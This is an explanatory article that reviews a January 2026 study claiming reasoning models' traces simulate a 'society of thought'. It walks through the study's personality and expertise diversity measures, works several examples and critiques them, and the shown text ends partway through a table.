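# Diversity of personality and expertise among the simulated voices of reasoning models: the January 2026 "society of thought" study

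## The study and its central claim

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Since 2024, developers have built reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working, often at great length, before they give an answer. This working is called a reasoning trace. It contains questions followed by answers, interruptions such as "Wait, that can't be right", and new attempts, so it reads more like several people talking a problem over than like a proof.

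In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models do well on hard problems partly because their reasoning traces simulate an exchange among points of view that differ in personality and expertise. They call this a "society of thought", an idea modeled on theories of collective intelligence in human groups. The claim is about one model writing one text, not a debate between several models. Below, "voice" means one of these points of view, which the paper usually calls a "perspective" and sometimes a "persona" or "agent".

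### Authors and publication

The study is by Junsol Kim, Shiyang Lai, Nino Scherrer, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Evans, who work at Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute. All except Lai declare employment at Google. Kim and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 15 January 2026. Evans presented it on 10 March at a workshop on social reasoning, which IVADO's *Social Reasoning and the Ecology of Thought* (2026) describes.

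The website of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference that met in Seoul in July, also lists *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, probably as a workshop paper. Two clues suggest this, though neither is conclusive. The study is missing from the list of accepted papers in Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026), which does include another paper by Lai and Evans. The main-conference entries in Hugging Face's *ICML 2026* (2026), a catalogue of the conference, also have web addresses in a different form from that of the study's page.

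The size of the claimed effect differs between versions. In an abstract with the same title on Google's research site, Kim, Evans and Lai (2026) attribute "over 60%" of reasoning models' accuracy advantage to conversation-like behaviour. The arXiv abstract gives no percentage, and a figure caption in the full paper gives the share as more than 20%.

### Reinforcement learning, judge models and the Big Five

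Reasoning models learn to write out long reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and a program checks the final answers and rewards each correct one. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make text like the rewarded attempts more probable. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the answer and a required layout, and nobody specifies how the reasoning should read. So if conversation-like text becomes more common under such training, either it helps the model reach correct answers or it accompanies something else that does. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the study is telling these two explanations apart.

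The comparison group consists of instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests but have no special training in long reasoning. They can still write out steps when prompted to, as they were in the study's examples.

Labeling some fifty thousand traces by hand was impractical, so Kim and colleagues used a judge model, a language model that labels or scores text. They mainly used Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, which received each trace with written definitions and returned counts.

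The study describes the voices using the Big Five personality dimensions, which psychologists usually measure by questionnaire. They are extraversion (outgoing or reserved), agreeableness (trusting or fault-finding), conscientiousness (thorough or careless), neuroticism (nervous or calm) and openness (imaginative or conventional). The judge model filled in a short questionnaire on behalf of each voice it had found.

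### Models and problems

The study compares two reasoning models with instruction-tuned models built from the same base models. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is paired with DeepSeek-V3, and both have 671 billion parameters. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba, is paired with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Size and early training are the same within each pair, so they can't explain a difference between its two models. The comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, however, because a difference could come from any part of the training after the two models split.

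The study also uses two instruction-tuned models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as baselines to help test whether size alone makes text more conversational. Apparently it doesn't, since the four instruction-tuned models range from 8 to 671 billion parameters and all score low. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the measurements describe an early generation of reasoning models.

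Each model attempted the same 8,262 problems once, producing 49,572 traces in total. The problems come from six benchmarks, which are standard collections of test questions.

| Benchmark | Problems | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| BigBench Hard | 4,436 | Short puzzles in logic and language, such as Boolean expressions, shuffled objects, dates and fallacies |
| MATH (Hard) | 1,145 | Difficult algebra, geometry, number theory and probability |
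| GPQA | 1,015 | Graduate-level science questions |
| MUSR | 710 | Murder mysteries, object placement, allocation of people to teams |
| IFEval | 524 | Requests with exact instructions on form; left out of the main accuracy analysis because the answers were hard to score |
| MMLU-Pro | 432 | Advanced questions from many academic subjects |

(The paper's methods section expands MUSR as a mathematics benchmark, which clashes with its own list of tasks.)

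More than half of the problems come from BigBench Hard, and some of those are very easy. On a difficulty scale from 1 to 7, the judge model rated object counting 1.15 on average and Boolean expressions 1.17, compared with about 5.5 for GPQA. Conversational text is also much rarer on the easy tasks. Traces averaged about six conflicts between points of view on GPQA's main set and about half a conflict on Boolean expressions. An average over all 8,262 problems is therefore weighted towards tasks that prompt little conversational reasoning.

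In one of the paper's worked examples, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 each rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." DeepSeek-R1's trace starts with "cast", followed by an objection that this can be less forceful than "flung". It then moves to "hurled", includes a doubt about whether "inferno" is too strong, and ends with "I hurled my hatred into the flames." DeepSeek-V3's trace is a single short paragraph that lists some synonyms and ends with the same choices, "hurled" and "flames". The judge model found seven voices in DeepSeek-R1's trace and one in DeepSeek-V3's.

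### The behaviours the judge counted

Kim and colleagues defined four conversational behaviours, which they treat as signs of an exchange among voices:

- Question and answer: the trace poses a question and later answers it ("What if...? Then...").
- Shift of perspective: the trace moves to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach.
- Conflict of perspectives: the trace expresses disagreement, correction or tension with another view ("No, actually...").
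- Reconciliation: the trace combines conflicting views or resolves them ("So perhaps both are true if...").

They also counted four cognitive behaviours, which earlier research had linked to accurate reasoning. The definitions come from a 2025 paper by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues:

- Verification: the trace checks a result against the target.
- Backtracking: the trace abandons a path that will not work and returns to try another.
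- Setting subgoals: the trace breaks the problem into smaller intermediate goals.
- Working backwards: the trace starts from the desired result and reasons towards the given facts.

The two lists overlap more than their names suggest, and a single reasoner could do everything in the first. Someone who drops one method for another has shifted perspective by this definition and has probably backtracked too. In one trace printed in the paper, a small model works on an arithmetic puzzle with a target of 14. It begins by trying four sums in a row and noting after each that the result is not 14. The judge recorded four questions with answers, four shifts of perspective, four conflicts and four verifications in that passage, though a reader might see only one person doing sums. The labels can still be used to count certain kinds of sentence, but a high count is weak evidence of a conversation.

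To check how consistently the labels can be applied, the study compared the judge with a human rater using the intraclass correlation, on which 1 means perfect agreement. For the conversational behaviours, agreement ranged from 0.63 (question and answer) to 0.86 (conflict). For the cognitive ones, it was 0.98 for verification but only 0.56 for subgoals and 0.58 for working backwards. Agreement was decent for the clearer categories, but this does not settle whether the categories mean what their names imply, since the human and the judge were rating the same behaviours.

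### How to read the coefficients

Most of the study's comparisons between models come as regression coefficients, written β. For the behaviours, the equation amounts to this:

behaviour present (1 or 0) = α + β(model) + γ × log(length) + μ(problem) + error

The outcome is 1 if the trace shows the behaviour more than once and 0 otherwise. The term α is a constant, and μ gives each problem its own baseline, so a problem that leads all six models to ask questions doesn't favour any of them. The term γ adjusts for trace length, because longer traces have more room for every behaviour. The term β is the difference between a model and its comparison model on the same problem at the same trace length.

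In a hypothetical example, two models each attempt 100 problems, and a judge finds the behaviour in 80 of the reasoning model's traces and 30 of the other's, a raw gap of 50 percentage points. The reasoning model's traces are four times as long, and each doubling of length, for a given model and problem, raises the chance of the behaviour by 10 points. The two doublings therefore account for 20 points of the gap. The remaining 30 are attributed to the model, so β is 0.30.

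These are the study's actual coefficients for the conversational behaviours:

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.345 | 0.459 |
| Shift of perspective | 0.213 | 0.378 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 0.012 | 0.293 |
| Reconciliation | 0.191 | 0.344 |

A trace from DeepSeek-R1 is about 35 percentage points more likely than one of equal length from DeepSeek-V3 to contain repeated questions and answers. The difference in conflict between the two models is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.127), and the main text omits it when listing the pair's differences. Conflict is arguably the behaviour that matters most for a theory about debate among voices, but at equal length only the QwQ pair shows a gap in it.

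Two cautions apply to the whole table. First, reasoning models usually write far longer traces than their counterparts, so traces of equal length on the same problem may be uncommon. Where the lengths barely overlap, the adjustment for length relies on the assumption that the chance of a behaviour rises linearly with the logarithm of length. Second, the yes-or-no outcome records whether a behaviour appears in a trace, but not how often. By Kim and colleagues' own count, the models differ in degree, with DeepSeek-V3 averaging 3.07 question-and-answer sequences per trace and DeepSeek-R1 averaging 6.74, although their discussion says such patterns "rarely occur" in non-reasoning models.

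When the outcome is a score for diversity of personality or expertise, β is a difference in units of that score rather than percentage points. With thousands of problems, even slight differences are highly statistically significant, so the size of a coefficient is more informative than its p-value.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Society of thought" combines claims that need different evidence. The most basic is that a trace contains several voices. This claim depends on the judge model's count, and it would fail if the judge tended to count a new voice wherever a text changes direction.

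The study also claims that the voices differ in personality and expertise, and that they differ more in reasoning models' traces than in those of instruction-tuned models. The evidence is the questionnaire answers and short descriptions of expertise that the judge supplied for each voice, along with some measurements of activity inside a model. A high count of voices doesn't show that they differ in these ways, since they could be nearly identical.

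The study's boldest claim is that differences among the simulated voices help a model reason more accurately. The study includes experiments on accuracy. Strengthening one internal feature associated with conversational surprise roughly doubled a small model's score on an arithmetic puzzle, and small models that first trained on written dialogues learned the puzzle faster than models that first trained on monologues. But both interventions make the text more conversational, so the gains might come from the dialogue, from the diversity of the voices, or from extra checking that accompanies both. A clean test of diversity would make the voices more or less alike while keeping the amount of dialogue the same.

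The personality scores measure how much the voices in a trace differ, not whether the trace's final answer was correct. The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"*, a news report on the paper, nevertheless presents the scores under the heading "Diverse personalities drive better reasoning".

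## How differences in personality are scored

After estimating how many voices a reasoning trace contains, the judge model fills in a short personality questionnaire for each one. Kim and colleagues turn the answers into five trait scores per voice, then measure how much each trait varies across the trace's voices. It is unclear whether the scores describe anything like personality, and the study includes no direct check of them.

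### The ten items

*Measuring personality in one minute or less* (Rammstedt and John, 2007) introduced the questionnaire, the BFI-10, as a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory. Every item completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who...", and the respondent picks one of five answers, from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly". Each trait has two items, one that raises the score when the respondent agrees and one that lowers it.

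| Trait | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | is outgoing, sociable | is reserved |
| Agreeableness | is generally trusting | tends to find fault with others |
| Conscientiousness | does a thorough job | tends to be lazy |
| Neuroticism | gets nervous easily | is relaxed, handles stress well |
| Openness | has an active imagination | has few artistic interests |

Answers run from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. For the items in the right-hand column, the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. The trait score is the average of the two numbers. If a voice agrees a little that it does a thorough job (4) and disagrees strongly that it tends to be lazy (1, which becomes 5), its conscientiousness is 4.5. Scores run from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A respondent who agreed strongly with all ten items would score 3 on every trait, because each pair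 would average a 5 and a 1.

Because the BFI-10 has only two items per trait, a single odd answer can move a score by as much as two points. Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues (2014), in *Big Five Inventory (BFI-10)*, call the scale reliable and valid, but say it gives only "a rough measurement" of personality in adults who answer surveys. By comparison, the IPIP-50, a public-domain questionnaire described in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), has ten items per trait.

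The judge's prompt, as printed by Kim and colleagues, contains the usual ten questionnaire items, starting with "Is reserved". Apart from their order, they match the list in *BFI-10 English Items*, a survey version from the German social-science institute GESIS. The study's methods section lists eleven items because it leaves out "is reserved" and splits two of the others in half. This is a mistake in the description, not in the scoring. If the judge had skipped "is reserved", the extraversion scores would lack the item meant to balance "is outgoing, sociable".

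### How the judge answers for a voice

Gemini-2.5-Pro reads the whole trace, decides how many voices it contains, and answers the ten items for each voice "as if you were that agent". The reasoning model is never given these items. In the same reply, Gemini writes a short description of each voice's expertise. It then divides the trace into passages and assigns each one to a voice. Because Gemini scores the voices before it assigns passages to them, each trait score is based on an overall impression of a voice rather than a definite set of sentences.

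Some of the items are hard to score from a reasoning trace. A chemistry trace, for example, offers almost no evidence about artistic interests or sociability, but the judge has to answer anyway. The judge's prompt allows only the five ordinary answers and lacks the "can't choose" option found in the GESIS version of the survey. The closest substitute is "Neither agree nor disagree".

The judge identifies the voices as distinct and then scores them all in the same reply, so it may also exaggerate the differences between them. This would inflate the absolute scores, but it would affect comparisons between models less if the exaggeration is equally strong in every trace with the same number of voices.

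### The formula

For any one trait, let v₁, v₂, ..., v_N be the scores of the N voices in a trace, and let m be their average. Personality diversity is the standard deviation of the scores:

P = √( [(v₁ − m)² + (v₂ − m)² + ... + (v_N − m)²] / N )

The printed formula for the average omits the division by N, evidently a typing error. Each trace gets five values of P, one for each trait, and Kim and colleagues do not combine them into an overall score. If there is only one voice, its score equals the average, so P is 0. If there are two, P is half the gap between their scores. P can be at most 2, when half of the voices score 1 and the other half score 5.

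This formula weights every voice equally, so a voice with one line of the trace can change P as much as a voice with twenty paragraphs.

P also tends to grow with the number of voices, even when the voices are no more varied in kind. If scores were drawn at random from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average P would be 0 for one voice, about 0.56 for two, 0.72 for three and 0.80 for four. A model whose traces contain more voices will therefore usually show more personality diversity, unless the analysis adjusts for the number of voices.

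### A worked example

One of the study's printed examples is a multiple-choice question from GPQA about a four-step chemical synthesis. The model must work out how many chemically distinct hydrogen atoms the final product has. The judge found five voices in DeepSeek-R1's trace and gave each a role and a set of scores. The last two rows are calculated from the formula.

| Voice | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
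|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner/executor | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Associative expert | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Visualizer/builder | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Critical verifier | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Pragmatist/strategist | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Average | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Standard deviation (P) | 0.73 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.47 | 0.84 |

For neuroticism, the five scores add up to 11, so the average is 2.2. The distances from the average are −0.2, −1.2, 2.8, −0.2 and −1.2. Their squares add up to 10.8, a fifth of that is 2.16, and the square root is 1.47.

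More than two thirds of that 10.8 comes from one voice, the visualizer/builder, which the judge described as "struggling with complexity" while it tries to construct and name large molecules. Its score of 5 means the judge strongly agreed that it gets nervous easily and strongly disagreed that it is relaxed. Without this voice, the diversity in neuroticism would fall from 1.47 to 0.50. The diversity in agreeableness also depends largely on one voice, the critical verifier, which rechecks earlier assumptions and points out errors. Without it, the figure would fall from 1.10 to 0.50.

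Conscientiousness also varies widely here, with the second-largest spread of the five traits (1.11), mainly because the pragmatist/strategist scores only 2. On average across the study, though, the voices of reasoning models are unusually alike in conscientiousness.

DeepSeek-V3's trace on the same problem contains a single voice, according to the judge, so its diversity is 0 on all five traits.

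### Results for the two pairs of models

Kim and colleagues compared each reasoning model with its instruction-tuned counterpart, one trait at a time. Each coefficient below is the difference in P between the two models, in points on the 1-to-5 scale, for traces with the same number of voices.

| Trait | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.567 | 0.825 |
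| Agreeableness | 0.297 | 0.490 |
| Openness | 0.110 | 0.268 |
| Extraversion | 0.103 | 0.253 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.291 | −0.402 |

All ten differences are highly statistically significant, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.03. The traits also rank in the same order in both pairs of models, which come from different companies. Whatever the scores measure, the pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one model.

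In a trace with two voices, P is half the gap between their scores. A coefficient of 0.567 then means that the two voices are about 1.1 points further apart in neuroticism in DeepSeek-R1's trace than in DeepSeek-V3's, which is more than a quarter of the scale's range. For QwQ-32B, the extra gap is about 1.65 points. The effects on openness and extraversion in the DeepSeek pair are small, at about a fifth of a point, when the smallest possible difference between two scores is half a point. The finding of "more diverse personalities" is therefore mostly about neuroticism and, to a lesser extent, agreeableness.

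Kim and colleagues name only the number of voices as held constant in this comparison. Their analysis of conversational behaviours also adjusted for trace length and gave each problem its own baseline, but they do not state whether the trait analysis did the same. Length could matter because a longer trace gives the judge more text in which to find a nervous or critical voice.

The "society of thought" study also doesn't explain how its equation accounts for the number of voices. A straight-line adjustment would fit badly because P jumps when a second voice appears and grows slowly after that. The misfit could shift the coefficients, but it would probably shift all five in the same direction. It therefore can't explain why diversity is higher for neuroticism and lower for conscientiousness.

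Kim and colleagues interpret the large effects on neuroticism and agreeableness as a sign that reasoning models' voices disagree with and challenge one another more often. They think the negative effect on conscientiousness means the voices are more consistently engaged and dutiful, and describe most of DeepSeek-R1's as "surprisingly disciplined and hard-working". They also note a resemblance to human teams, for which earlier research had linked variety in extraversion and neuroticism to better performance and variety in conscientiousness to worse performance.

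The coefficient alone doesn't show how conscientious the voices are, because a small standard deviation means only that their scores are similar. Five voices would have a diversity of 0 whether they were all equally careless or all equally careful. The printed examples do suggest high levels. Kim and colleagues print scores for ten voices across the chemistry trace and four others, and six have the maximum conscientiousness score of 5. Almost any voice working on a problem looks like someone who "does a thorough job", and scores near the top of a scale can't vary much, so part of the uniformity may come from the questionnaire.

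Neuroticism shows the opposite pattern. Nine of the ten voices score 2 or less, and the visualizer/builder scores 5. Ten voices are too few to be sure these examples are typical, but if they are, higher diversity in neuroticism mostly means that one voice in an otherwise calm trace sounds anxious.

### Do the scores measure personality?

The study did not directly test the judge's questionnaire answers about personality. Its main test of the judge, on transcripts of human debates, covered the number of speakers, who said what, and the diversity of their expertise. Its comparisons with a human rater covered conversational, social and cognitive behaviours. The only support for the trait scores is the indirect finding that DeepSeek-R1's traces also activate a wider range of personality-related features in another language model.

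Research on people gives some idea of how well language models infer traits from text. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used the same ten-item questionnaire, the BFI-10. In interviews, 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences, and they answered the questionnaire about themselves in the same session. Three language models predicted these answers from the transcripts: GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama-3.3-70B (also a baseline in the society-of-thought study) and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

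The predictions were stable but inaccurate, so a model's consistency does not show that its judgments of personality are correct. When Zhu and colleagues ran a similar small model, GPT-4o Mini, three times on the same interviews, its answers to most items agreed closely, with intraclass correlations between 0.86 and 0.93. But the highest correlation between any model's predictions and people's own answers was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", which accounts for about 7% of the variation in the answers. For whole traits, the highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait.

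In their results for single items, the predictions of all three models correlated negatively with people's answers to "is outgoing, sociable" and "has few artistic interests". Those are half of the items used to score extraversion and openness. The predictions were relatively good for "is generally trusting" and "tends to find fault with others", though the correlations were still weak. If the same holds for reasoning traces, the study's result for agreeableness has somewhat better support than its results for extraversion and openness, which are also the smallest.

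The amount of text also mattered. When GPT-4o Mini was given about 100 words of an interview, its correlations were below 0.06 for most traits, and with about 1,000 words the best reached roughly 0.22. Voices in a reasoning trace may have very little text. In the sentence-rewriting example, Kim and colleagues describe one voice as a checker of meaning with low agreeableness and high neuroticism. The lines the judge assigned to it include an objection that "deep-seated" was not in the original sentence and a doubt about whether "inferno" is too strong. A reader would struggle to learn anything about a person's temperament from a few remarks like these.

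Earlier studies got slightly better results from other kinds of writing. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* summarizes two of them. In one, by Peters and Matz, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred traits from Facebook posts, and their scores correlated with people's own at 0.29 to 0.33. Openness and extraversion were the easiest traits to predict, almost the reverse of the result from the interviews. In the other, by Piastra and Catellani, ChatGPT-4 reached correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 on written text, but its stated confidence was a poor predictor of its accuracy. The traits a model can infer seem to depend a good deal on the kind of text, so neither result can safely be applied to reasoning traces.

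This research is limited evidence for scoring voices because none of its tests used Gemini-2.5-Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4.1 Mini. More importantly, the tests measured success by agreement with people's self-reports, and there is no self-report from a voice in a trace for the judge to match. A fairer test for voices would be whether human readers give the same answers as the judge after reading the same passages, or whether a voice gets similar scores from the first and second halves of its lines. Kim and colleagues report neither test.

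A judge that tends to give extreme scores would also inflate the standard deviations. Zhu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether their own models do this. They report in their results that trait predictions lean towards moderate and high scores, but write in their discussion that the models favour extreme values over moderate ones. In the chemistry example, 7 of the 25 trait scores are exactly 1 or 5. A general tendency towards extreme scores would enlarge the differences between reasoning models and their counterparts, but would not create them by itself.

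Some of the printed scores look doubtful even without an outside standard. DeepSeek-V3's chemistry trace leaves the structure of the first product "unclear" and ends by calling 8 "a reasonable estimate", which is the wrong answer. Its one voice nevertheless has a conscientiousness of 5, so the judge must have agreed strongly that it does a thorough job. (The same row of the table describes this voice as an expert in creative writing, an evident copying error, so the scores may be misplaced as well.)

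The descriptions in the text can also suggest stronger traits than the scores do. In one trace from the reinforcement-learning experiment, a small model tries to reach 14 in the arithmetic puzzle. Kim and colleagues describe one voice in the trace as high in openness and extraversion, and refer to reflection "marked by Neuroticism". In the printed table, the two voices score 1.5 and 2 on extraversion. Both score 2 on neuroticism, so the trace's diversity in neuroticism is 0 by the study's formula.

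### Personality or self-correction?

More basically, the trait scores may not add anything to what the study had already counted. Reasoning models doubt their results and correct them. In a person's speech, frequent doubt might suggest nervousness, and frequent correction of others is fault-finding almost by definition. A judge filling in a personality questionnaire for such text will naturally score the doubt as neuroticism and the corrections as low agreeableness. The finding that reasoning models have more diverse personalities could therefore be another way of reporting that the models correct themselves.

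The way the judge separates voices makes this more likely. Its prompt lists corrections, reconsiderations and shifts to error correction as signs of a new voice, along with personality traits themselves. If the judge assigns the corrections to a separate voice, that voice will look disagreeable and the rest will look agreeable by comparison. Dividing the text this way raises the standard deviation, and would do so even if the text came from one person who proposed an answer and then found a mistake in it.

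Other counts in the study fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues also had the judge label social roles, using a scheme for small groups that the sociologist Robert Bales published in 1950. One of the roles is showing tension, which they define to include expressing uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 3.82 instances and DeepSeek-V3's 0.14, while QwQ-32B's averaged 9.65 and its counterpart's 0.03. Disagreement differed less, at 2.56 against 0.49 in the DeepSeek pair and 3.09 against 0.16 in the QwQ pair. Tension shows the largest gap among the three roles that the study groups as negative (tension, disagreement and antagonism). The gaps in tension and neuroticism are both larger in the QwQ pair. These averages don't adjust for length, and reasoning traces are much longer, so the true contrast is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

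The voices in DeepSeek-R1's traces differ more in agreeableness than those in DeepSeek-V3's, but the judge could have inferred a disagreeable voice from the extra conflict in DeepSeek-R1's traces. Without adjusting for length, they average 3.19 conflicts of perspectives, compared with 1.50 for DeepSeek-V3's. At equal length, DeepSeek-R1's traces are no more likely to show repeated conflict, which seems to suggest that agreeableness scores reflect more than conflict. But the two results aren't really comparable, because the agreeableness result may not adjust for length.

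The scores are still meaningful. "Tends to find fault with others" is a fair description of the critical verifier's lines, and the Big Five can describe how a passage reads without implying a personality behind it. Interpreted this way, the scores mean that some passages in reasoning models' traces sound calm while others sound anxious or critical, and that instruction-tuned models show less of this variation. It is unclear whether the trait scores contain any information beyond the counts of doubt and correction.

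The study's existing data could partly show whether the trait scores duplicate its counts of tension, disagreement, conflict and verification. If Kim and colleagues added those counts to the trait regressions and the differences in neuroticism and agreeableness largely disappeared, the scores would be mostly redundant. An experiment could go further by removing expressions of worry from the traces while keeping every check and correction, for example by replacing "Wait, that can't be right" with "The result is incorrect". If diversity in neuroticism then fell sharply while the reasoning stayed the same, the trait score would be measuring tone.

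## How differences in expertise are scored

The study scores expertise without a questionnaire. The judge model writes a short description of what each voice is good at, a second model turns each description into a list of numbers, and Kim and colleagues calculate how far apart the lists are. This is a reasonable way to measure how much the descriptions differ, but it is less clear whether they describe expertise, because many give a voice's job within the reasoning rather than a subject it knows.

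### From descriptions to vectors

Following its prompt, the judge writes a short, open-ended description of each voice's "domain expertise and cognitive function". In their methods section, Kim and colleagues give two examples of these descriptions, "Theoretical Physicist specializing in model abstraction" and "Software Engineer focusing on algorithmic efficiency".

The study compares such phrases by turning them into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A list of two numbers corresponds to an arrow on a sheet of paper, where the first number is the distance across and the second is the distance up. A list of hundreds of numbers can't be pictured this way, but the same mathematics applies, and any two vectors still have an angle between them.

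The vectors come from EmbeddingGemma-300M, a small Google model that converts a text into 768 numbers. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (*EmbeddingGemma*, 2025) trained it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, along with texts that do not. Training made the vectors of matching texts point in similar directions and pushed the others apart. It also spread all the vectors out, so the vectors of two unrelated texts should be roughly at right angles.

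The cosine distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths do not affect it.

Converting the descriptions to vectors adds some error of its own. EmbeddingGemma scored 74.7 out of 100 on sentence-similarity tasks in a multilingual benchmark. A vector also reflects a text's whole meaning, so two descriptions of the same specialty can be some distance apart if one adds details about working style. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained the model on texts labeled with a task, such as search. Kim and colleagues don't report which label they used, if any, so another team might get slightly different scores.

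### The formula and a worked example

Let e₁, e₂, ..., e_N be the vectors for the N voices in a trace, and let ē be their average, which is the centre of the group. The printed formula for expertise diversity is:

E = √( [(1 − cos(e₁, ē)) + (1 − cos(e₂, ē)) + ... + (1 − cos(e_N, ē))] / N )

Here cos(e₁, ē) is the cosine of the angle between the first voice's vector and the centre. A trace with one voice scores 0.

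Suppose a trace has two voices and, for simplicity, each vector has two numbers instead of 768. Let the vectors be (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), which both have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. Their average, (0.75, 0.433), points halfway between them, so each vector is 30 degrees from the average. The cosine of 30 degrees is 0.866, so each distance is 1 − 0.866 = 0.134. The average of the two distances is also 0.134.

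The printed formula then takes the square root, which gives 0.366. But in the results, the methods and a figure caption, Kim and colleagues call the measure a "mean cosine distance", which would be 0.134. They have posted only one version of the paper on arXiv, so there is no correction to show which of the two they calculated.

The square root may well be intentional. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the square of the straight-line distance between their tips, so the square root of the average cosine distance resembles a standard deviation, the measure the study uses for personality diversity.

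Both versions rank traces in the same order, because a larger average always has a larger square root. But the square root enlarges small distances, so it exaggerates the difference between a trace with one voice and a trace with two slightly different ones.

### Results for the two pairs of models

DeepSeek-R1's traces score 0.179 higher on expertise diversity than DeepSeek-V3's (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.196). QwQ-32B's traces score 0.250 higher than Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct's (95% confidence interval 0.231 to 0.269). As with the personality traits, the gap is larger in the QwQ pair.

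The size of these differences depends on the formula. An instruction-tuned model's trace containing two voices with identical descriptions would score 0. For a reasoning model's trace with two voices on the same problem to score 0.179, their descriptions would have to be about 70 degrees apart under the plain mean, but only 29 degrees apart with the square root. For a score of 0.250, the angles are 83 and 41 degrees. Since unrelated texts should be about 90 degrees apart, the plain mean would imply that the voices' descriptions have very little in common, while the square root would imply a moderate difference.

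The number of voices also complicates the comparison, because E, like the personality measure, tends to grow with it. Kim and colleagues state that they held the number of voices constant when they compared personality diversity, but they don't say this about expertise. If all N vectors have the same length and the cosine of the angle between every pair is c, the cosine of the angle between each vector and the centre is √((1 + (N − 1)c) / N). With every pair 60 degrees apart, c is 0.5, and the scores are as follows.

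| Voices in the trace | Plain mean | With the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.134 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 0.428 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.475 |
| 7 | 0.244 | 0.494 |

In this example, moving from one voice to two raises the square-root score by 0.366, about twice DeepSeek-R1's advantage over DeepSeek-V3. If the analysis did not adjust for the number of voices, the reported differences could arise only because the judge finds several voices in reasoning models' traces and often just one in other models' traces. The differences would then provide little information beyond the number of voices.

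Kim and colleagues also map the descriptions by reducing each one's 768 numbers to two and plotting it as a point. They report that related skills lie near one another. An example they give of high diversity is a trace whose voices draw on theoretical physics, analytic reasoning, finance and creative writing, which lie far apart on the map.

The map is a check on the vectors, and it looks as expected for a model trained to place similar texts together. It can't show whether the judge described the voices correctly, and the distance between physics and finance on the map doesn't measure how often a single trace contains both.

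### The test on human debates

Better evidence for the expertise scores comes from people whose expertise is on record. Kim and colleagues gave the judge transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed, and it described the expertise of each speaker it detected. They then calculated the diversity of expertise in each debate from these descriptions and from the participants' real biographies. The two measures had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.59). A Spearman correlation is 1 if both measures rank the debates in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

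A correlation of 0.55 is moderate. If the two measures follow a roughly normal joint distribution, the judge's descriptions would correctly identify the more diverse of two randomly chosen debates about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too unreliable for comparing the diversity of expertise in two individual traces. Averages over thousands of traces are more dependable because random errors mostly cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one kind of model, and a test on human speech can't detect them. For instance, the judge might write more varied descriptions for any text full of hesitations and restarts, which are common in reasoning traces.

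Some of the correlation may come from the number of speakers. The debates had two to eight participants, and the judge estimated this number well, with a correlation of 0.86. Because E tends to rise with the number of vectors, larger debates will usually score higher on both measures. A judge that counted speakers correctly but wrote arbitrary descriptions would still produce a positive correlation. Comparing only debates with the same number of speakers would remove this effect, but Kim and colleagues don't report that comparison.

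Expertise is probably also easier to recognize in a debate than in a reasoning trace. Debate speakers often mention their professions, and moderators tend to introduce them by their credentials. The voices in a trace have no careers to mention, so the judge must infer their expertise from what they do. The biographies also cover professional backgrounds, so the test mainly measures whether the judge can tell an economist from a lawyer. It offers much less support for descriptions of a voice as a planner or a checker.

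### Fields of knowledge and jobs in the reasoning

Diverse expertise usually means that a group's members know different subjects. The five voices the judge found in the chemistry trace don't fit this meaning well. The table below summarizes their descriptions, separating each voice's job from the subject matter mentioned.

| Voice | Job in the reasoning | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| Planner/executor | Breaks the problem into steps and predicts the outcome of each | Reagents and synthesis |
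| Associative expert | Recalls similar cases and suggests hypotheses | Reactions and common patterns of synthesis |
| Visualizer/builder | Tries to construct and name structures | Three-dimensional molecules |
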